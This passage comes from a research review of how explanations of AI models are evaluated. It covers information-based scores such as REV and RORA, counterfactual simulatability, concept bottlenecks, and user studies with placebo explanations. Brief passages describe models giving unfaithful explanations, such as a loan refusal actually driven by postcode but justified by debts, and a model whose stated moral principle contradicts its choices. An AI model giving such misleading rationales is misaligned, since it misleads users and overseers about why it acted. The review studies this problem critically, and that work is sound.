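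REV rests on usable information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced. Ordinary mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, even if nobody who intercepts it can read it. Usable information counts only what readers from a chosen family V can extract, such as all the versions of one language model that training could produce. If Y is the answer, B the vacuous sentence and R the explanation, then

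H_V(Y|B) = the lowest average of −log f[b](y) that any reader f in V can achieve

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R,B)

Here f[b](y) is the probability the reader assigns to answer y after reading b. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the quantity "observer-relative" and notes that its value for a single item can be negative.

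To compute REV, Chen and colleagues train two readers on correct answers and human explanations. One reader, g′, sees only the vacuous sentence, and the other, g, also sees the explanation. The score for one item is

REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. If the probability stays at 0.6, REV is 0. If it falls to 0.3, REV is −0.69, a sign that the explanation supports a different answer.

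On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations, those explanations averaged 0.79. A model's explanations averaged 0.58 when it answered before explaining and 0.56 when it explained first. Online workers who judged how much information the explanations added ranked them in the same order. LAS scored the model's explanations higher when it explained first, and also gave high scores to the vacuous sentences.

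On the sentence pairs, human explanations scored only 0.075 and generated ones less than 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to templates, but the comparison sentence probably also contributes. That sentence paraphrases "X implies Y", "X contradicts Y" or "X is not related to Y", so it already contains the label. If g′ gives the right label a probability of 0.99, even a perfect explanation can add only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01, so the explanation about the stick would score almost nothing.

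Commonsense questions pose a different problem, because g′ is not given the question or the list of options. It may be unable to identify which words of the vacuous sentence are the answer, so an explanation can score by repeating those words. "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" scored 0.34 as an explanation of where people keep old pictures, slightly more than the 0.32 for a human explanation of what a space shuttle is.

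Chen and colleagues also used REV to score 250 knowledge-base sentences that contained the answer but did not necessarily explain it. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same answers, so REV can separate large groups. But for a question about where to put a car, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 and the human explanation scored only 0.48, so a developer should not rely on REV to judge a single explanation.

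### Making the reader ignore the giveaway words

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that people judge an explanation after reading the question, not after reading a vacuous sentence. In their experiment, simply restating the question earned 0.436 under REV, more than any set of explanations in their main comparisons. They use the question as the baseline instead and train the reader to ignore words that give the answer away:

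1. Train a small, simple classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words that influence it most. A small classifier is unlikely to learn to reason, so these words are probably shortcuts.
2. Blank out those words and let another model fill the gaps as if each possible answer were correct. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the facts around it stay the same.
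3. Train the reader on all versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards one way of predicting that works best on every version. The correct answer is the same in all of them, so the altered words are useless for predicting it.
4. Train a second reader on the question alone, then compare the two on new, unaltered explanations:

RORA = average of [log p(y|x,r) − log p(y|x)]

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with lists of relevant facts. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the facts include that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The researchers compared these facts with explanations that they had deliberately made worse:

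| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks both sets of facts above both restatements. When its first three steps were left out, the answer alone scored 0.673, close to the 0.693 that a reader gains by going from even odds to certainty. Including those steps cut the score for stating the answer by about 94%. RORA's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgements, compared with 0.05 for REV, which is a clear improvement but still makes RORA a weak guide to any one explanation.

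Explanations can also give the answer away by elimination. One ECQA question asks which town is known for disco. The human explanation names Rio de Janeiro, then rules out the other options, in one case by stating that a hotel "is not the town known for disco". Human explanations on this dataset scored 1.30 under RORA, which is high given that going from five equally likely options to certainty would score ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Some of that score may come from eliminations that give no reason. Step 1 averages each word's influence over the whole dataset, so it could easily miss words that give the answer away in only one question.

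RORA's scores also depend on its settings. If the penalty in step 3 is too strong, the reader ignores useful words too, and all scores fall towards zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not check whether an explanation is factually correct.

### Measures for current language models

Newer work often applies the same comparison to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) measures how much a reasoning text Z reduces uncertainty about the correct answer:

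I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

This formula does not correct for explanations that restate the answer. If the text ends with "so the answer is 5", the remaining uncertainty can be close to zero whatever came before. The paper also computes the reduction in uncertainty after each step, which can show which steps add information. *IAPO* (2026) computes a similar quantity for every token and uses it to reward informative reasoning during training. A token that states the answer could earn a high reward because it removes the remaining uncertainty.

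It therefore matters how early a text states the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning from models that had seen the correct answer with reasoning from models that had not. Seeing the answer made models more likely to state it in the first fifth of the text, with 45% to 49% of texts doing so, up from about 36%. Models trained on the texts written after seeing the answer wrote longer reasoning and did worse. For competition mathematics, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds where a text first states the answer by searching for the number. When the answer can take several forms, it uses another language model to find the first statement.

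*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models increasingly long portions of a reasoning text and records when they begin to answer correctly. A second score, based on entropy, is high if the gains in accuracy are spread evenly over the text. With four portions, the score would be 2 bits if each added the same gain and 0 if the whole gain came from one. This penalizes a text that states the answer in its first sentence, but also a sound argument that depends on one crucial step.

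An average gain in accuracy can also hide harm. If reasoning text corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right ones wrong, the average gain is zero. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) therefore counts these two changes separately when one model reads another's reasoning.

Other researchers use a language model as a judge. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) has GPT-4o list everything in an explanation that does more than repeat the answer, and counts the explanation as informative if the list is not empty. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a model rates from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge an explanation adds to the claim it assesses. Both methods need few resources and can catch plain restatements. But the first test would also pass an explanation that adds only an irrelevant fact. REV and RORA at least require the new material to support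 the answer.

The simplest check is a list of forbidden words. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) excluded explanations that contained terms such as "survived" or "expired" before scoring the rest. This filter would miss paraphrases such as "the patient went home a week later". Researchers who use such a filter should report how many explanations it removed, because otherwise a model that usually reveals the outcome could get a good score for the few explanations that remain.

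### The score depends on the reader

Scores such as RORA and REV are only comparable if they come from the same reader. When Jiang and colleagues replaced T5 with DeBERTa as the reader, the RORA score of the same human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. Chen and colleagues tried four readers for REV, and the sources of explanations ranked in the same order with each reader but got different scores.

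A language model is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Hase and colleagues took the reader's role themselves for 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations gave the answer away correlated at 0.53 with the model's. The correlation was only 0.29 for the gain from an explanation.

Another problem is that more capable readers may solve the task without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on new texts, half of which the classifier had got wrong. On several datasets, these readers matched more than 70% of the outputs when given only the task description and class names. Matching every correct output would account for only 50%, so the readers must also have reproduced more than 40% of the classifier's errors.

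Adding explanations helped only slightly with three of the four readers, and the pattern reversed with Llama-3.1-8B. So a small gain can mean that the explanation carries no information, that the reader did not need it, or that the reader could not use it.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" makes the reader depend more on the explanations, but it also lets an explanation score well by restating the answer. Poché and colleagues added a baseline that explains a prediction only by naming the class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon", and it beat every other concept-based method. They tested written reasons only when the class names were visible, but a reason that mentions the profession would probably have the same advantage if the names were hidden.

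They recommend including such a baseline, using several readers, and choosing difficult tasks on which the model makes many errors. Their readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

### Information about the answer is not information about the model

LAS measures how well a reader predicts the model's own answers. REV and RORA use readers that learn from correct answers, so they measure how well a text supports an answer, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

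In one test, Chen and colleagues gave a model the correct answer and asked it only to write a reason for it. Its explanations scored 0.78 on ECQA, almost the same as the 0.79 for human ones. These explanations cannot describe how the model reached the answer, because it was given the answer. Jiang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and the other models the answers to explain, so GPT-4's high RORA score does not show how it would have answered the questions itself.

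REV can be just as high when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues used it to score the reasoning of two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. For both models, the reasoning scored similarly whether the answer was correct or incorrect.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's input, so they knew what had changed its answer. One question was what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day. Without noise, the model answered "get tired", and its explanation scored 1.36. With enough noise, it answered "backache" and explained that this is "the state of being unable to move backwards or forwards". That explanation scored 1.33, although it did not mention the noise that had changed the answer.

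LAS has a related weakness, even though it uses the model's own answers. A model could refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode and then write a detailed explanation citing their debts. LAS would still rise if that explanation helped the reader predict the refusal. To expose the false reason, a tester would have to change the debts and the postcode separately and see which change alters the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores explanations in a similar way, by whether they help predict the model's answers to altered inputs.

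## Whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model

A good explanation should let a reader predict how the model's output changes when someone alters the input. Günther and colleagues set a weaker standard for an informative explanation, which only has to rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's prediction for the original input would alone allow.

### What an explanation rules out

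Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone. Someone who earns 40,000 gets a score of 0.5, and the explanation is the gradient, which shows the score rising by 0.02 per extra thousand. A reader will probably conclude that someone who earns 50,000 would get 0.7. But at least two models fit this explanation, where x is income in thousands:

A(x) = 0.5 + 0.02·(x − 40)

B(x) = 0.5 − 0.02·(x − 40) + 0.001·sin(40·(x − 40))

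Model B lowers the score as income rises, apart from ripples of at most 0.001. At an income of 40,000, the ripple is steep enough to change the slope from −0.02 to +0.02. The two models therefore have the same score and gradient there, but the applicant with an income of 50,000 gets 0.30 from Model B and 0.70 from the other model. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients can be uninformative even when the reader knows the model stays close to some straight line.

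The remedy is again a limit on how fast the slope can change, and the gradient helps only readers who know this limit. If the slope changes by at most β per thousand of income, the score at x differs from the straight-line guess by at most ½·β·(x − 40)². With β = 0.001, the applicant with 50,000 must score between 0.65 and 0.75, which rules out model B.

A self-explaining architecture also limits what the model can be, but this limit may not be enough to make its explanations informative. Günther and colleagues show this for additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add the results. For these models, the post-hoc method SHAP reports exactly how far each feature's contribution is above or below its average. The explanation is still uninformative if each function can be a decision tree of unlimited depth, because the contribution of income could then be high at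 40,000 and low at 40,001. SHAP is informative if the functions are constant within the cells of a fixed grid, as in a model that treats all incomes in the same band alike, or if they are decision trees of limited depth.

The same reasoning applies to a concept bottleneck model. A reader can work out the prediction from the concept scores and the weights of a linear label predictor, but the network that computes those scores from an image is as unrestricted as any other. Unless the scores are grounded, a reader can't use the explanation of one photograph to predict the model's output for the next.

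Some explanations are informative even for very complex models. Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant with an income of 40,000 that 45,000 would have been enough. From this alone, the applicant learns only the model's decision at 45,000. If the bank also guarantees that this is the closest income at which the decision changes, the applicant knows that the model refuses everyone between 35,000 and 45,000. Günther and colleagues note that practical tools don't give this guarantee, because they search for a nearby alternative without proving that it is the nearest.

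These theorems concern what a reader can exclude with certainty. By that standard, even many gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. A reader who considers model B far-fetched can still make a good guess from one gradient, so researchers also need to test how well explanations work in practice.

### Tests on new and altered inputs

In forward simulation, a reader predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then predicts the output on an altered version of that input. An explanation that only restates the label helps little in either test, because the reader already knows the original output and has to predict the output on a different input.

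Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to written explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Language models write altered questions that the explanation might help to answer.
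2. People infer from the explanation how the model would answer each one, or mark the question as impossible to infer.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two scores summarise the questions for which people could infer an answer:

precision = share of these questions on which the model gave the inferred answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

For example, if an explanation lets people infer answers to eight of ten questions and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 75%. "All birds can fly" has higher generality than "eagles can fly" because it applies to a wider variety of questions.

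On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 77%, and those from GPT-4 had 81% to 84%, though both models are now old. Precision barely correlated with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was (0.01), although the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.39. Asking people whether an explanation is convincing is therefore no substitute for having them use it to predict the model's answers.

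As a check, Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can detect explanations that don't fit the model. But the score does not show how much an explanation helps, because readers might have predicted most of the answers without one.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing comparison with a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

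NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 30%. The test paired each record, such as a description of a heart patient, with another real record that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers and predicted the answers of 18 other models.

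Explanations from all 18 models made the models easier to predict, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Average NSG varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

Most of this benefit did not depend on a model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the original gain. The remainder is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models can't infer, but much of the benefit may come simply from reading a sensible argument for the answer.

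Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

These readers were all language models, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct answers in 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models that did the task gained about 15 or 31 percentage points in accuracy, depending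 on the model.

Some of that larger gain may come from the language models answering more often, since they could decline to guess. On the questions that people also judged, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, while random answers to yes-or-no questions would match about half the time. So a developer can't assume that an explanation that helps a language model will also help a customer.

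Comments from Hong and Roth's participants suggest that people predicted the model well when its explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the altered question. They struggled when the alteration concerned a condition the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct guess.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines longer outputs. It reports that explanations helped readers predict a model's news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. The paper suggests that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. This seems plausible, because an explanation of one medical suggestion can't list everything else the model believes about medicine.

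### Causes of behaviour in real conversations

Most of these tests use short questions with a fixed set of answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

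An investigating language model found thousands of such cases and tested its guesses by editing the prompts. Each edit became a prediction question about whether it would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points in either direction, and "no" if it changed by at most 15. The wrong guesses make good test questions because they were plausible enough for the investigating model to try.

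Karvonen and colleagues used these questions to evaluate three post-hoc tools that read a network's internal activity. One answers questions about the activity, another describes it in sentences, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, lists the names of active features. None of them helped another language model predict the effects of the edits better than it could from the conversation alone. This was true of predicting models from three companies.

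The tools usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that writes sentences explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. In a concept bottleneck that takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a list of active concepts may be no more useful than the output of these tools, but the label predictor's weights also show how each concept affects the prediction. It would be worth testing whether those weights give readers the advantage that the tools did not.

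Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer such questions about themselves. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts not used in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. So a model can learn to predict how an edit would affect it without becoming much better at explaining why.

### How many concepts a reader can use

A fully specified explanation doesn't help a reader predict the model if it is too long to apply. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 people recruited online, using an interface based on HIVE. Participants saw a photograph of a place and ticked the concepts it contained, such as "bed" or "lamp". The software added up the weights of the ticked concepts and showed a total for each of four possible classes. Another group saw only example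 images that the model had assigned to each class.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not tested | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column counts the class with the highest total as the participant's prediction.

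Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Their evidence is that people got worse at recognizing concepts as the number grew, and that only 6% said they preferred an explanation with 64 concepts. But prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and no group worked with more than 32. The limit is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the study didn't measure a point at which people stop being able to predict the model.

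The test was also easier than ordinary use, because there were only four classes and the software did the arithmetic. The researchers selected photographs for which the correct concepts would lead to the model's prediction, so anyone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The whole gap between 100% and about 64% is therefore due to errors in recognising concepts.

A user of a concept bottleneck model can follow a single prediction without identifying the concepts, because the model provides their scores. But to predict the model's output for the next image or check a score, the user has to recognise the concepts. Limiting the number of concepts per prediction only partly helps. The bird model of De Santis and colleagues may use about five concepts for a prediction, but it selects them from a list of 278, and the user doesn't know beforehand which ones it will use.

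In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the output of models that estimated apartment prices from numerical features. They varied the number of features and whether people could see the model's weights. People predicted the output better when the model had few features and they could see its weights. An architecture that makes its calculation visible can therefore help people predict its output, at least when the calculation is short.

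### Showing examples without an explanation

A developer can also show people a set of inputs with the model's outputs and let them look for patterns. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people who saw only examples were nearly as accurate as those shown concepts and needed less time. An explanation is hard to justify if people predict the model no better with it than with examples alone.

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested the baseline more directly. They generated pictures of two kinds of animals, built from blocks, that differed in leg position. Colour and block shape were also associated with the kind of animal in the training data, so the model learned to use them. Background and posture were irrelevant.

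The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed answers from 192 of them after excluding poor responses. Participants judged whether each of the five attributes mattered to the model. One group saw 50 images in columns, arranged by how certain the model was of each animal. A second saw concepts as highlighted regions in example images. A third saw counterfactual images, which showed how a picture would have to change to alter the model's certainty. The table gives the share of correct judgements. Guessing would score 50%.

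| What people saw | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Background | Block shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with predictions | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |

People who saw concepts did worse than guessing, so the concepts must have misled them. This result doesn't apply to every concept-based explanation, because the method extracted unnamed concepts from an already trained model, and they were only weakly related to its output, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.34. Highlighting part of an image also can't show whether a concept is an animal's colour or its shape, because both occupy the same part. A concept bottleneck with the named concepts "red" and "round" would avoid that problem.

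Overall, the counterfactual images did not perform statistically significantly better than the baseline. They helped people discover that colour mattered, but made them worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant. The images changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that the model used the background.

Sixt and colleagues also found that many participants mistakenly expected a relevant attribute to have the same effect in every image. One argued that colour could not matter because both kinds of animals included blue ones. Most people who reasoned this way missed the influence of colour. Readers of a fully visible linear model could make the same mistake, since a concept with a large weight can influence every prediction without determining any of them on its own.

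A newer study shows why the baseline is still needed. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested a model that drives a simulated car and explains its actions with prototypes, which are typical situations from its training data. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, and another 25 saw only a sentence about how the car had learned. Both groups rated whether the car would drive safely in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in the ten familiar scenes, and the two groups rated those similarly. It failed in the other ten, which had unfamiliar roads and obstacles, and there the people who had seen prototypes were more likely to expect unsafe driving.

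Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures. But the car failed in every unfamiliar scene and succeeded in every familiar one, so participants only had to notice which scenes looked unusual. Any pictures of ordinary driving could have helped them do that, whether or not the model used those pictures as prototypes. To test whether the prototypes themselves help, a study would need a group that sees pictures of ordinary driving that are not prototypes, and some unfamiliar scenes in which the car drives safely.

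## Whether people make better decisions with the explanations

A decision study gives people a task with known answers and measures how often they get it right, rather than how well they predict the model's output.

### The comparison a decision study needs

Suppose radiologists have to say whether an x-ray shows a fracture, and researchers divide them at random into four groups. The results are invented.

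| Group | What the radiologists see | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The x-ray | 70% |
| Prediction only | The x-ray and the model's prediction | 78% |
| Placebo | The same, with a placebo explanation | 80% |
| Explanation | The same, with the real explanation | 84% |

Of the 14-percentage-point difference between the top and bottom rows, 8 points come from the prediction, 2 from having any text to read, and 4 from the explanation's content. A developer who compared only those two rows would wrongly credit the explanation with all 14.

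Extra text can change people's decisions even if it tells them nothing new, because they may slow down and look at the x-ray again, or assume that a model that gives reasons must be good. A researcher can control for this with a placebo, made by restating the prediction in more words or by showing the explanation of a different case. An explanation from another case has the right length and style, but it may contradict the x-ray and mislead people. A restatement avoids this problem, but people may notice that it adds nothing.

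Average accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. If a task has two possible answers, then

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

where a is the share of cases the model gets right, r is the share of its right predictions that people accept, and w is the share of its wrong predictions that they accept. Suppose an explanation raises r from 85% to 95% and w from 45% to 65%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises from 79% to 83%. In a test where half the predictions are wrong, the same explanation lowers accuracy from 70% to 65%. It has made people more willing to agree, and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. A study should therefore report r and w separately.

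People in this example would probably report more trust in the model because they agree with it more often, but the rating wouldn't show that they also accept more of its mistakes. People's confidence in their decisions is informative only if it is higher for right decisions than for wrong ones. They may be satisfied with an explanation mainly because they like its style, and people in HIVE were often convinced by explanations for wrong predictions.

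### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with all of these groups except the placebo. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The models used six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows. The researchers added a group that could also switch any concept on or off and watch the prediction change.

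Everyone judged ten items without learning whether they had been right. The model was right about eight of the ten, so a person who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of help were better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For the sparrows, only the two concept groups did better than no help, but they were not significantly better than the label-only group. Being able to edit the concepts barely changed the averages.

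Concepts helped people in different cases in the two tasks. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This is the best evidence in the two studies that concepts can help people catch a mistake. In the sparrow task, concepts raised people's accuracy from 85% to 90% when the model was right. The published averages imply that people with fixed concepts correctly judged only half of the images the model got wrong, no better than people who saw only the label.

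Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks, and especially the option to edit concepts, can improve on a model that shows only its label. The evidence for an improvement in overall accuracy comes from one analysis of the sparrow study. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly above the label-only group's (p = 0.049). But the label-only group must also have included people who would never have edited anything, and nobody can identify and exclude them. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This is a fair point, but extra effort may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

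Another imbalance is that Bogani and colleagues excluded more people from the groups with less help. Of the 196 people they excluded from the sparrow study for failing an attention check, 130 were in the group without help, 38 in the label-only group and 28 in the two concept groups combined. If inattentive people do worse, these exclusions raised the scores of the groups with less help, so the table understates the benefit of the model and perhaps of the concepts.

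People mostly edited concepts the model had gotten wrong. They changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the correct ones, compared with 22% and 9% for the emails. On sparrow images where they made at least one change, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% on the others. For the emails, editing made no significant difference.

Wrong concepts can also lead people to a wrong answer when the model's prediction is right. In an exploratory analysis of sparrow images that the model had classified correctly, each additional concept error lowered the odds of a correct answer by 28% among people who could not edit the concepts. People who could edit them showed no such effect, perhaps because they could see that correcting the error left the prediction unchanged.

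Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested concept bottlenecks on experts and lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All twelve saw the model's concepts and could change them with sliders, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped. The seven who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five were right 78.0% of the time.

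The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they changed a concept, compared with 81.8% of the other images. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections helped doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy justified, since 65.6% is close to the model's 70% accuracy. But a doctor can agree with 70% of the diagnoses without those being the correct ones. Doctors may also have changed concepts mainly on images where they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

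In the lay study, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Furby and colleagues divided them into eight groups of 13, which differed in the model's accuracy and in what people could see. Showing concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one. The combined effect was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which counts only improvements. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Making corrections did not significantly improve accuracy.

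Players did agree with the model more often when they made corrections (86.7% of the time) than when they didn't (77.1%). But choosing any move the model suggested, before or after a correction, counted as agreement, so a player who moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted would count as agreeing. More agreement would have been useful with the accurate model, because it was right 98.9% of the time on test data and every group that used it did worse than that.

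Corrections usually made the concepts more accurate but not the model's predictions. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the model rely on different concepts. Leakage, which they did not measure, could produce the same pattern.

### Placebo explanations

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the missing control to written explanations. The study used a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity consumption. Language models turned its SHAP values, which show how much each feature contributed to a forecast, into short texts. Readers then judged whether the forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30%, or by more. Some readers saw the text for that week, some saw a text for a different week, and some saw no text. All saw the SHAP values and the model's average errors.

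| Text shown | Correct | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants were more confident with both kinds of text, although the increase for the wrong week's text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content.

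These readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same language models that had written the texts, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The task was also a poor test of whether the texts carried information. The forecast was off by 5–15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always gave that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than any group in the table. The size of an error also depends on how much the household actually used, and even a perfect explanation of the forecast may contain little information about that.

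In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the consumption figures fed into the model so that they were implausible for the season, and asked readers whether each forecast was reliable. Readers recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no text, and 15% when a text described the altered figures as if they made sense. This experiment had no placebo, so any fluent text might have had the same effect.

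The texts explained a finished model and had no part in its computation, so the numbers do not apply to self-explaining models, but the same control can be used with them. A developer could show people the concept scores of another image with the same predicted label and see whether their decisions get worse. If the decisions don't get worse, the real scores were not informing them.

Two studies by the same group show that people can make better decisions with real explanations than with placebos. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the ages at which fictional Americans should claim their state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the best answer. A second group also saw a placebo, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third saw the answer with a reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan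 should claim later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then faced ten new cases without explanations.

People who had read reasons were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for those who had read nothing. The advantage over the placebo was significant, but the advantage over no text was significant only when Shymanski and colleagues scored answers by the bonus people earned, not by the error in years. The placebo and reason groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which texts were useful.

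Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had run a similar study with chess puzzles. A placebo explanation said that the recommended move was the most advantageous, while a real one might say that it attacked the king and rook at once. During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. On later puzzles without help, people who had read real explanations scored significantly higher than the placebo group, but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. Without the later test, the placebo could have looked like useful teaching. Satisfaction again did not differ. The evidence is weaker than in the pension study, because only 70 people remained in the test after the researchers removed unfinished and very slow attempts, and the score rewarded speed as well as correct moves.

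In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and measured what people had learned, not whether an explanation helped with the case in front of them. The studies show that a placebo control can detect useful content, which makes a null result from one more meaningful, but they do not show that models produce explanations this good.

### Reasoning traces

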